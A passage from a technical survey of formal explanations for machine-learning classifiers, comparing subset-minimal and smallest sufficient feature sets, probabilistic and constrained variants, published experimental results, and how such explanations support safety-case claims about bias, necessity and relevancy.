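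The remaining step is to find the smallest k that reaches δ. Computing the exact probability for a linear model is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, but sampling gives a good estimate. About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many features the model has. Sampling cannot distinguish 0.95 from 0.9499999, though, and the size of the smallest set may depend on that difference.

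Subercaseaux and colleagues get around this by allowing some slack in δ, arguing that a bank customer will hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of applicants. Their algorithm picks a random threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to land very close to any of the relevant probabilities, and finds the smallest set for that threshold. A bank that needs the true probability to be at least δ can aim slightly above it. For a given slack and failure probability, the running time is roughly proportional to the number of features. Koriche and colleagues describe this as the main positive result to date on probabilistic explanations.

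For neural networks, choosing the smallest δ-sufficient set and computing the probability for a given set are both hard. Wäldchen, MacDonald, Hauch and Kutyniok proved in 2021 that finding the smallest δ-sufficient set is hard for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable in NP with an oracle for PP. PP contains problems of deciding whether most possibilities have some property. NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, so relaxing the guarantee makes the exact problem harder in theory than finding the smallest strict explanation. Sampling can still estimate the probability for one given set on a network of any size, as long as the network runs fast enough to evaluate thousands of inputs.

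### Explaining the whole model instead of one decision

Bassan and colleagues treat all of these problems as the search for a small set S with v(S) ≥ δ, where the value function v measures how well S explains a single decision or the model's behaviour as a whole. For a single decision, v(S) is the probability in the definition of δ-sufficiency. For the whole model (a global explanation), v(S) is the average of that probability over all inputs x. This average is the probability that a randomly drawn input and a second one drawn to agree with it on S get the same class.

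This average behaves much better than the probability for a single decision, as the original grid shows.

| Features fixed | Decision at (1, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 41/81 ≈ 0.51 |
| one | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The global value never falls when we add a feature to S. To see why, take a group of inputs that agree on S, where a share p get one class and the rest get another. Two random members get the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into subgroups whose shares average to p. The average of their squares is at least the square of their average, so the chance of agreement cannot drop.

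For global explanations, the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal set. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If we replace the distribution with a fixed dataset, it also takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

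A global explanation, however, can work well on average and badly for a particular input. In the grid, feature 1 averages 5/9 but gives only 1/3 at (1, 1). A refused applicant could likewise get an explanation that works badly for their own case. Using a dataset also creates a loophole. If every row has its own account number, fixing the account number leaves each row alone in its group, so the value is 1 and the account number by itself counts as a perfect explanation of the model.

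Requiring δ = 1 globally is too strict to be useful, because the only subset-minimal set then contains every feature that can ever affect the output. With δ below 1, the number of subset-minimal sets can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

### How close a greedy search gets to the smallest global explanation

A greedy algorithm for small global explanations starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises v the most, until v reaches δ. How close the result is to the smallest possible size depends on how the gains change as the set grows. Bassan and colleagues show that when features are independent, the global value for sufficient sets is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the grid, adding a feature to the empty set raises v by 4/81, and adding it to the set containing the other feature raises v by 36/81.

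Global contrastive explanations are sets of features that, when allowed to vary, change the prediction with probability at least δ on average. Their value function is submodular, so the gain from adding a feature shrinks as the set grows. Finding the smallest set is therefore a version of set cover, and the greedy algorithm's set exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset.

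For sufficient sets, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much a feature's gain differs between adding it first and adding it last. The term matters because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose that a model's output depends only on whether two of its 100 yes-or-no features are equal. Fixing any single feature gains nothing, so the greedy algorithm may add all 98 irrelevant features first and return 100 features when two are sufficient. The guarantee puts no useful limit on the size of the set in such cases.

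Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a fixed factor of the smallest size for a single decision by a neural network or tree ensemble, even if the dataset has only one row.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

Strict sufficiency covers every combination of feature values, including ones that cannot occur, such as a pregnant man. We can limit the guarantee to possible inputs and still require it to hold for all of them. Upward closure still holds, so the deletion algorithm still works.

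Every sufficient set remains sufficient when we remove impossible inputs, so explanations can shrink. But new explanations can also appear, and some of them are misleading. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no features in which the classifier returns 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0. Suppose feature 2 must be 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. For the input (0, 0), both {1} and {2} are now sufficient, because feature 2 can be 0 only if feature 1 is 0. The classifier doesn't use feature 2, but {2} is still both subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal.

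When explanations only have to hold for realistic inputs, the smallest one can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose a model approves a loan when income is high and debt is low, and a bank gives its premium card only to customers who meet both conditions. For a cardholder, the subset-minimal explanations are {income, debt} and {card}. The cardinality-minimal one is {card}, even though the model ignores the card. This explanation also covers fewer cases, because customers with high income and low debt get the loan whether or not they have the card. If every combination of yes-or-no features is possible, a smaller explanation always covers more inputs, but this can fail under constraints like the bank's card rule.

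Constraints can also increase the number of subset-minimal explanations. In another example from Cooper and Amgoud, the classifier returns the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With n = 21 and every feature equal to 1, any ten of the other 20 features form a subset-minimal explanation, which gives 184,756 of them. The last feature on its own is also a subset-minimal explanation. It is the cardinality-minimal one, and the one we would want here.

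Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing explanations by the possible inputs they cover, and keeping one only if no other covers all the same inputs and more. This drops {card} in favour of {income, debt}, and {2} in favour of {1}. Among explanations that cover the same inputs, they prefer subset-minimal ones. Without constraints, this gives the ordinary subset-minimal explanations.

Explanations that pass this test are harder to find than ordinary subset-minimal ones. To confirm that an explanation passes, we must find, for every rival that would cover more, a counterexample showing that the rival is not sufficient. This problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete. We can find such an explanation with at most n calls to an oracle for this test, whereas an ordinary subset-minimal one needs only an NP oracle.

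As with ordinary subset-minimal explanations, the search takes polynomial time if we check explanations only against the rows of a dataset. But explanations of different decisions can then contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this with a classifier that recognises mammals. If the dataset contains no unusual animals, "it milks its young" can explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" can explain why an eagle is not. A platypus milks its young and lays eggs, so the two explanations imply opposite classes for it.

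## How much larger a non-shrinkable explanation is than the smallest

A subset-minimal explanation can contain almost every feature of an input when a single feature would do. To see this, extend the three-feature example to n features:

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND ... AND xn), at the input where every feature is 1.

Feature 1 is sufficient by itself. The other n − 1 features are sufficient together, and none can be removed, because freeing one would allow an input where both it and feature 1 are 0. The two subset-minimal explanations therefore have 1 feature and n − 1 features. For an image of 784 pixels, the sizes are 1 and 783.

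The ratio cannot exceed n − 1. A ratio of n would require one feature to be sufficient and the full input to be subset-minimal. Both cannot hold, because if one feature is sufficient, the others can be removed.

As in the three-feature example, the deletion algorithm returns the larger set only if it tests feature 1 first. If the order is random, feature 1 comes first with probability 1/n, so the output has fewer than two features on average.

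### A short explanation that most orders miss

For other functions, a random order almost always gives the larger explanation. Take 102 features, all equal to 1, and let

f = (x1 AND x2) OR (at least 10 of the other 100 features are 1).

Features 1 and 2 form the smallest explanation, since no single feature is sufficient. Any 10 of the other 100 features also form a subset-minimal explanation, and there are about 17 trillion such sets.

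If the deletion algorithm tests the features in a random order, its output depends on how many of the other 100 features remain when it first reaches feature 1 or 2.

- If at least 10 remain, they guarantee the decision, so the algorithm removes feature 1 or 2. From then on it needs 10 of the other features, and it ends with exactly 10.
- If fewer than 10 remain, the algorithm has to keep both feature 1 and feature 2. It then removes everything else.

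The algorithm removes every feature it tests until it reaches feature 1 or 2, because these two are enough on their own. It keeps the one it reaches first only if fewer than 10 of the other 100 features remain, which means it has already removed at least 91. This happens exactly when features 1 and 2 are both among the last 11 in the order, which is true for C(11, 2) = 55 of their C(102, 2) = 5,151 possible pairs of positions. The probability of finding the smallest explanation is therefore 55/5,151, or about 1.07%. Every other order gives an explanation five times as large.

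With 1,000 other features instead of 100, the probability falls to 55/501,501, or about 1 in 9,100. Changing one feature at a time doesn't suggest a better order, because the class stays at 1 whichever feature we change.

### The measurements from 2019

These functions show how large the difference can be, but not how large it usually is. In their 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues measured it on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and tried to explain the decision on every input, once with the deletion algorithm and once with the implicit hitting set algorithm.

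They allowed 1,800 seconds in total for each dataset. The deletion algorithm finished on all 12 datasets, and the search for smallest explanations finished on nine. The table covers only those nine and gives times for the faster of the two kinds of solver they used.

| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal, average size | Smallest, average size | Excess | Average seconds, subset-minimal and smallest |
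|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 2% | 0.15 and 0.29 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 3% | 0.34 and 2.03 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 6% | 0.20 and 0.41 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 9% | 0.32 and 5.14 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 14% | 0.07 and 0.67 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 15% | 0.15 and 1.01 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 15% | 0.15 and 0.74 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 22% | 0.06 and 2.89 |
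| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 32% | 0.13 and 0.25 |

On average, the deletion algorithm kept 0.8 features more than necessary. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations "seems questionable", given how much longer they take to find. That conclusion fits hepatitis, where the search took almost 50 times as long to save two features. It fits voting less well, where the largest relative saving required about a tenth of a second per input.

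The paper's summary overstates the gap because its two averages cover different sets of datasets. Subset-minimal explanations contain 60.5% of the features on average across all 12 datasets, while the smallest explanations contain 52.6% across only nine. On those same nine datasets, subset-minimal explanations average 58.2%.

The three datasets without smallest explanations include the two with the most features, so the gap on larger inputs remained unknown. The search might have finished with more time, since 1,800 seconds allowed only 2.6 seconds for each of the 691 inputs in the largest dataset. On 784-pixel images of digits, however, it found no smallest explanation within an hour.

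The experiments used a laptop with 8 GB of memory and 2018 solvers, so the times are mainly of historical interest. The explanation sizes don't depend on solver speed, but they come from very small networks.

### Larger gaps in additive models

More recent comparisons use models designed to make smallest explanations easier to find. A neural additive model computes its score by adding the outputs of small networks that each read a single feature. Deletion order matters a lot in these models because every freed feature uses up part of the same safety margin.

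Suppose a model accepts an input with a score 10 points above the threshold. Two of the input's features could each lower the score by 5 points, and ten others by 1 point each. If the deletion algorithm tests the two large ones first, it frees both, which uses up the whole margin, so it has to keep the other ten. If it tests the ten small ones first, it frees them all and keeps only two.

Testing features in order from the smallest possible loss to the largest always gives a smallest explanation of such a model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses a verifier to find this order, and compares the results with deletion in a fixed order and in a sensitivity order, which starts with the features that seem to affect the output least. The table gives the average number of features kept.

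| Dataset | Smallest | Fixed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 | 16.27 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.82 |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 5.59 | 15.60 | 9.45 |

The sensitivity order almost closed the gap on CREDIT but had almost no effect on Breast Cancer, where the explanations remained four times the smallest size. Some of the excess may come from the verifier, since the algorithm keeps a feature when a query ends without an answer. But the example with ten points shows that ordinary additive models can produce gaps of this size without verifier failures.

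Purely additive models can't represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* adds small networks that read two features at a time. If these networks link features only into small, separate groups, the paper's algorithm can still find smallest explanations, in a number of rounds that grows linearly with model size. The researchers tested it on nine datasets, restricting the guarantee to a ball of ε = 0.1. The table gives the average percentage of features kept and the average time the two deletion baselines took per input.

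| Dataset | Smallest | Fixed order | Sensitivity order | Seconds, fixed and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 172 and 166 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 79 and 59 |
| California Housing | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 10 and 10 |
| Heart Disease | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 921 and 1,445 |
| Adult | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 1,070 and 1,090 |
| COMPAS | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 1,334 and 168 |
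| HELOC | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 2,991 and 3,216 |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 582 and 2,216 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 | 3,064 and 1,620 |

On German Credit, which has 20 features, this means about 6 features compared with 13 or 11. On HELOC, which has 22 features, it means about 5 compared with 12 or 14.

### Runs that stopped too early

The largest gaps are on the datasets where deletion was slowest, which suggests that some runs hit a time limit. A run that stops early keeps every feature it never tested, so its output can be larger than a subset-minimal explanation.

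The paper lists the time limit per input as off by default, but mentions a budget of 3,600 seconds for its follow-up experiments. If that budget applied to HELOC, where fixed-order runs averaged 2,991 seconds, at least about two thirds of those runs took over half an hour. The paper doesn't report how many deletion runs finished on the sparse models. On denser models, with a small network for every pair of features, fixed-order deletion finished on only 4 of 200 German Credit inputs, and both it and the paper's own method finished on only 70 of 2,000 HELOC inputs.

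The reported averages also seem to include unfinished runs. For the dense Diabetes model, an exhaustive search finished on all 154 inputs and found smallest explanations with 0.62 features on average, or about 95 features in total. A hitting set search finished on only 72 of those inputs, but its reported average is 4.81 features. If that average covered only the 72 finished runs, their explanations would contain about 346 features in total, more than the smallest explanations of all 154 inputs combined.

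Besides being limited by time, the baselines check sufficiency with approximate bounds, so they may keep a feature that an exact verifier would free. The exact searches also had errors. On the dense California Housing model, the exhaustive search and the hitting set search both finished on all 4,128 inputs, but their explanations averaged 1.26 and 1.17 features. The averages would be equal if both searches had always found the smallest size, so at least one of them missed some smallest explanations.

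The fairest comparisons are on Breast Cancer, Diabetes and California Housing, where the deletion runs took less than three minutes on average. On these datasets, the fixed order gave explanations about 50%, 32% and 8% larger than the smallest, compared with 6%, 10% and 1% for the sensitivity order. The explanations were so small that the average difference was below a quarter of a feature on all three datasets.

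### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 2019 conclusion holds on the datasets where the 2026 deletion runs were quick. On German Credit and HELOC, the smallest explanations were less than half the size of those from fixed-order deletion, but we can't tell from the published averages how much of this difference would remain if every run had finished. Some of it would probably remain on HELOC, because the ratio there is similar for the purely additive model, whose deletion runs took only about two to four minutes on average.

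The ratio also depends on the region the guarantee covers. Ignatiev and colleagues required explanations to hold over the whole input space, and their smallest explanations kept about half of the features, which leaves little room for a large ratio. On glass, the smallest explanations averaged 7.68 of the 9 features, so even the entire input would have been only 17% larger. When the guarantee covers only a ball around the input, the smallest explanations are often much shorter, so a few extra features increase the ratio more.

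Both studies use heart disease data with 13 features. In the 2019 study, explanations found by deletion averaged 8.13 features on heart-statlog and the smallest averaged 7.09, a difference of about one feature, or 15%. In the 2026 study's sparse model, explanations found with the fixed order averaged about 3.2 features and the smallest about 2.5, a difference of 0.7 features, or 30%. The gap was smaller in features but twice as large as a percentage, although some of the 2026 runs may have stopped early.

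The models also differ. In an additive model, the separate losses from each deletion add up, so one badly chosen early deletion can use up the margin that would have allowed many others. Small fully connected networks may behave differently. Neither study trained both kinds of model on the same data with the same guarantee, so we can't separate these causes.

For images, we can only bound the gap. If two searches find subset-minimal explanations of different sizes, the larger one is not the smallest possible. For the convolutional MNIST network in *FAME*, the average sizes for VeriX+ alone and for the combined method imply that the explanations from VeriX+ were at least 41% larger than the smallest ones, and possibly much more. The ratios that Bassan and Katz reported suggest an upper bound, with explanations on average at most 61% larger than the smallest for digits and 19% for clothing,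 if those ratios are true guarantees. The two results come from different networks, so they don't conflict.

### Choosing a better order

Changing the order in which deletion tests the features is the least computationally demanding way to get a smaller explanation. The gains can be large, as on CREDIT, but they are unreliable. In the sparse models, the sensitivity order gave smaller explanations than the fixed order on six of the nine datasets and larger ones on Heart Disease, Bike Sharing and HELOC.

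*FAME* points out that the search for a good order is circular, because we want to know in advance which features matter, and that is what the explanation is supposed to tell us. A sensitivity score also measures features one at a time, but a feature's effect may depend on which others are free.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* predicted that the gap between a non-shrinkable explanation and the smallest one would grow with the margin, the distance between the score and the decision threshold. For the dense models, the paper compared the margin with how many more features fixed-order deletion kept than the paper's own method. The correlation was 0.79 on COMPAS and 0.65 on Heart Disease, but slightly negative on Breast Cancer, Diabetes and HELOC. Across all datasets it was only 0.16, so the margin is not a reliable guide to which decisions deserve a longer search.

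### Running the search more than once

We can also run the deletion algorithm several times in different random orders and keep the shortest result. How well this works depends on the share of orders that lead to a short explanation. In the example with 102 features, 65 runs give a slightly better than even chance of finding the two-feature explanation. A 95% chance takes 280 runs, or 28,560 checks at 102 checks per run. Testing all 5,151 pairs of features would take fewer checks and would be certain to find it.

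Exhaustive search by size is therefore worth trying when we suspect that a very short explanation exists. On the dense models with eight features, it took a median of 6.5 seconds per input for California Housing and 41 seconds for Diabetes. On German Credit, which has 20 features, it did not finish on any of the 200 inputs.

Later runs can also use the results of earlier ones, by first testing the features that appeared in the explanations found so far and then the rest in random order. In the 102-feature example, the first run will probably return 10 of the other 100 features. The second run frees those 10 first, then returns either features 1 and 2 or 10 others from the 100. At most ten such sets use up the 100, so the search finds features 1 and 2 by the eleventh run, after at most 1,122 checks.

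The trick works because the short explanation shares no features with the long ones. When explanations overlap, first testing features from explanations already found can lead the search away from the smallest one, so mixing in some purely random orders is sensible.

Later runs can also reuse every check, because upward closure extends each answer to other sets. A program that stores the sufficient sets and counterexamples can answer many later checks without calling the solver.

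### Stopping with a known range

Repeated runs can only lower the size of the best explanation found, so we also need a lower bound to know when to stop. Contrastive sets can provide one. In the 102-feature example, 12 counterexamples are enough to prove that no single feature is sufficient. Each counterexample keeps ten features at their original values, one of features 1 and 2 and nine of the other 100, which proves that none of those ten is sufficient alone. If deletion has returned 10 features, the smallest explanation has between 2 and 10.

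The algorithm for sparse additive models narrows such a range from both ends. It uses the verifier to compute an interval for how much each group of features could lower the score. It then works out the most features it can free within the margin, once with the upper ends of these intervals and once with the lower ends.

In the earlier additive model with a margin of 10, the verifier might have shown only that each of the ten small features can lower the score by 0.8 to 1.2 points, and each of the two large ones by 4 to 6. With the largest losses, we can free eight small features for a total of 9.6, so the remaining four features form a sufficient set. With the smallest losses, freeing all ten small features uses 8 points and leaves too little of the margin to free a large one, so every explanation has at least two features. If further checks narrow the small losses to between 0.9 and 1 and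 the large ones to between 4.5 and 5.5, both calculations give two features, so the smallest explanation has two features and the search can stop.

The program stops after ten rounds of narrowing by default. If the two answers still differ then, the set it has found is sufficient, but we know only a range for the smallest size.

Even when the two answers agree, the proof applies only to the kind of explanation the program searched for. For the dense models, the researchers use a stricter condition, in which each small network may assume a different value for the same free feature. For a patient whom the model classified as free of heart disease, they report an explanation with five features, compared with eight from sensitivity-ordered deletion. They claim that no explanation has four or fewer, but their method proves this only for explanations that meet the stricter condition. On the same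 dataset, the exhaustive search for ordinary explanations finished on 14 of 61 patients and found explanations averaging 2.07 features, so this patient may well have a shorter one.

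## Safety claims that rest on sufficiency or on particular features

Whether a smaller explanation is worth a longer search depends on what someone wants to prove with it. This matters in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were first formally used in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability, technical robustness and human oversight among the elements of the agency's framework.

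Safety engineers also use "abductive", but in a sense closer to Peirce's. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "abductive reasoning" to mean inferring the cause of a failure. Its example is a risk management system that kept crashing after long use. Engineers suspected memory leaks, corrupted data or overheating, and tests confirmed the leaks.

### The output stays the same whatever the other readings are

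Suppose a safety case claims that, with certain sensor readings, a monitor raises the alarm whatever the other sensors show. The argument has four premises:

1. The listed readings form a sufficient set over some domain of allowed inputs.
2. Every situation that the claim covers lies in that domain.
3. In each of these situations, the listed sensors have the same values as in the explained input.
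4. The model that the verifier analysed is the model in use.

None of the premises requires the explanation to be minimal. In the three-feature example, f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1), feature 2 is superfluous in the set {1, 2}, but fixing both features at 1 still guarantees that the output is 1. Dropping feature 2 would extend the claim to more inputs without making it more certain. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, calls abductive explanations well suited to aerospace and structural uses that require formal certification. The reason it gives is strict logical entailment, which any sufficient set provides.

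It is easy to overlook that a sufficiency claim holds only over the domain the verifier checked. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm when 3a + b is at least 3.2, where a and b are readings between 0 and 1. The current readings are a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so the score is 3.5. If the verifier lets each free reading move by at most 0.1, then {b} is sufficient, because with b fixed, a can fall only to 0.8, which gives a score of 3.2. This proves only that the alarm sounds when b = 0.8 and a is between 0.8 and 1. If a later falls to 0.5 while b stays at 0.8, the score is 2.3 and the alarm does not sound.

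A small perturbation ball is a reasonable domain for imperceptible noise, the use that *FAME* mentions. A broken sensor's reading can change by much more than such a ball allows.

Noise also affects the features that the explanation fixes. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.79, both within 0.1 of the original readings, the score is 3.19 and there is no alarm. For continuous sensors, the claim needs a stronger check in which the listed readings can vary within their measurement error. With an error of 0.01, {b} fails this check. The set {a} passes because the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.89 + 0.7 = 3.37. Both sets have one feature and are smallest explanations within the ball, so neither kind of minimality favors {a}.

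A domain can also exclude combinations of readings that should be impossible. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that returns 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no features is 1. At (0, 0) it returns 0, and a sufficient set needs both features. If feature 2 is always 1 when feature 1 is, then feature 2 is sufficient by itself. Suppose the features are two smoke detectors and, when both work, the second always trips if the first does. If the second detector breaks, the input can be (1, 0), and the classifier returns 1 even though a reading of 0 on feature 2 was supposed to guarantee a 0. A safety case that relies on such a constraint needs evidence that the constraint holds when equipment fails.

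*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), a paper on explaining a model's confidence, notes that the correctness of an abductive explanation refers to the predicted class. The guarantee covers nothing else about the output, so confidence could fall from 99% to 51% without violating it. If a system passes every decision below 90% confidence to a person, the sufficiency check has to treat "pass to a person" as a separate class.

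Some tools produce explanations that don't satisfy even the first premise. If two inputs with different classes share an explanation, it cannot be sufficient for either. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) reports such cases for networks that explain a decision by pointing to similar parts of training samples. A bug in a verifier would undermine the premise too. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore calls for certifying the computed results as well as for rigorous definitions.

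### The decision does not depend on a given feature

A bank may want to show that a decision doesn't depend on a protected feature such as gender. A hospital may want to show that a diagnosis doesn't depend on a spurious feature, such as a mark the scanner leaves on the image. Each claim needs only one sufficiency check, which tests whether all the other features together are sufficient for the outcome. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it, and the same check tests for this.

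We don't need a verifier for a feature with few possible values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, point out that running the model once for each value is enough to answer the question, even for a neural network. The same works for a few features together. If gender has two values and ethnicity has eight, there are 16 combinations, so 15 runs beyond the original are enough. A mark that covers 400 pixels has far too many combinations to run, so we need a verifier.

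Protected features must vary together in this check. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with a college that admits applicants with good grades if they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob, a man from a rich hometown, has good grades but failed the exam. If only his gender or only his hometown changes, he is still admitted because of the other. Changing both leads to a rejection, so the decision is biased, but testing each feature separately would not have shown this.

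We can also test for dependence by computing an explanation and checking whether it contains the protected feature. If the feature is absent, the decision doesn't depend on it, because the explanation is sufficient without it. If the feature is present, the decision may or may not depend on it. Suppose feature 2 is protected in the three-feature example. It appears in the subset-minimal explanation {2, 3}, but {1} is also sufficient, so changing feature 2 alone cannot change the output.

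A smallest explanation can cause the same false alarm. If feature 1 is protected instead, the smallest explanation contains only that feature, but the decision still doesn't depend on it because {2, 3} guarantees the same output.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every subset-minimal explanation contains a protected feature. One explanation without protected features is therefore enough to prove that the decision does not depend on them. If such an explanation exists, the deletion algorithm finds one when it tests the protected features first.

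If a subset-minimal explanation contains a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about someone. Lisa is a woman with good grades who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two subset-minimal explanations, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. Her own admission is unbiased because the first explanation doesn't include hometown, the protected feature, but the second shows that the classifier makes a biased decision about someone else. For example, two women with good grades who both failed the exam get different decisions if only one comes from a rich hometown.

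The general argument is short. Let S be a subset-minimal explanation for x that contains a protected feature p.

- Without p, S is not sufficient, so some input z agrees with x on the rest of S and gets a different class.
- If we give z the value that x has for p, the new input agrees with x on all of S, so it gets the same class as x.
- The two inputs differ only in p and get different classes.

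The first step needs S to be subset-minimal, because the model may ignore a superfluous feature in a sufficient set. S doesn't need to be a smallest explanation. The deletion algorithm also supplies z, the counterexample it found when it decided to keep p.

The argument assumes that the new input is allowed, but it may not be when features constrain each other. In Cooper and Amgoud's two-feature example, this is how a feature that the classifier ignores forms an explanation by itself.

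A decision that provably doesn't depend on a protected feature can still depend on a stand-in for it. Another of Cooper and Amgoud's classifiers returns 1 if a person is a woman or is pregnant. Only women can be pregnant, so it returns 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. For a pregnant woman, {pregnant} is a sufficient set, so under this check the decision doesn't depend on gender. If we treat pregnancy as protected too, the check detects the bias.

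These checks concern one decision at a time. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the approach to describe, in logic, all of a classifier's biased decisions.

### A feature takes part in some explanation, or in all of them

In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature necessary for a decision if every subset-minimal explanation contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. One of their classifiers has four yes-or-no features and returns 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the subset-minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant, feature 4 is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary.

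By the duality, a feature belongs to every subset-minimal explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. The independence check from the previous claim therefore also settles necessity, with the answer reversed. Every sufficient set contains a subset-minimal explanation, so a necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set too. Looking only at smallest explanations would be misleading. In the three-feature example, the only smallest explanation is {1}, but feature 1 is not necessary.

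Few features meet this condition. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their fast test "bittersweet" because necessity is such a strong requirement. A system with redundant sensors may have no necessary readings, since the others can make up for any one sensor.

A safety case also can't conclude that the output will change whenever necessary readings are wrong. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that returns 1 if feature 3 is 1 and features 1 and 2 are equal. At (1, 1, 1) all three features are necessary, and changing any one of them changes the output, but changing features 1 and 2 together does not.

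Relevancy is the claim that depends on subset-minimality. If we counted every sufficient set, every feature would be relevant, because the set of all features is sufficient. If we counted only the smallest explanations, feature 2 in the three-feature example would be irrelevant, although features 2 and 3 together determine the output at (0, 1, 1). Subset-minimality excludes sets with unnecessary features but keeps longer explanations in which every feature is needed.

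To show that a feature t is relevant, we only need to find one sufficient set T that stops being sufficient when t is removed. Huang and colleagues prove that every subset-minimal explanation inside T then contains t, so T doesn't have to be minimal. In their example, {1, 2, 4} is sufficient and {2, 4} is not, which shows that feature 1 is relevant. To show that t is irrelevant, we have to rule out every such T.

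For a decision tree, the list of leaf sets shows directly which features are relevant. Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe how to remove every set that contains another, and the relevant features are those that appear in the remaining sets. The four-feature tree from earlier has the sets {2, 4}, {2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1}. After removing {1, 2}, which contains {1}, all four features still appear, so all four are relevant. Feature 1 is also necessary, because it forms a set by itself.

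For monotone classifiers, Huang and colleagues use a SAT solver to propose sets of features that contain t, and run the model at most twice per set. If a set is not sufficient, later sets must include one of the features it left out. If a set is still sufficient without t, later sets must omit at least one of its other features. The table shows one possible run for feature 4 in the example.

| Set proposed | Sufficient? | Sufficient without 4? | Rule for later sets |
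|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 4} | yes | yes | not both 1 and 2 |
| {1, 3, 4} | yes | yes | not both 1 and 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | yes | yes | not both 2 and 3 |
| {1, 4} | no | | include 2 or 3 |
| {2, 4} | no | | include 1 or 3 |
| {3, 4} | no | | include 1 or 2 |

The last three rules require at least two of features 1, 2 and 3, but the first three forbid every pair of them. No set is left to propose, so feature 4 is irrelevant. For feature 1, the search could stop after one proposal, such as {1, 2}.

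The difference in cost between the two questions is large. The second column assumes that each feature has a small number of possible values.

| Model | Is the feature necessary? | Is the feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| decision tree | linear time | polynomial time |
| free binary decision diagram | linear time | NP-complete |
| monotone classifier | a few runs | NP-complete |
| decision set | a few runs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
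| neural network | a few runs | in Σ₂ᵖ |

A small ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so the hardness result for decision sets also applies to networks. Deciding relevancy for a network is therefore as hard as deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists, even though relevancy is defined using only subset-minimal explanations. For a monotone classifier, we can find one subset-minimal explanation by running the classifier once per feature, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether some other one contains the feature we care about.

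### The model decides for the right reasons

The most ambitious claim is that the model reaches its decisions for reasons an expert would accept. The usual argument for this is that a computed explanation contains only legitimate features. The claim doesn't follow, because the same decision may have other explanations that include illegitimate ones.

Suppose the three-feature function is a pneumonia classifier, where feature 1 is a shadow on the lung, feature 2 is one hospital's mark on the image and feature 3 is the use of a portable scanner. For a patient with all three, the smallest explanation is {1}, which looks medically sound. But the model would give the same diagnosis to a patient with a clear lung and the other two features. A deletion run that tests the shadow first returns {2, 3}, which wrongly suggests that the model ignores the lung. A single explanation of either kind is therefore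 weak evidence about which features the model relies on.

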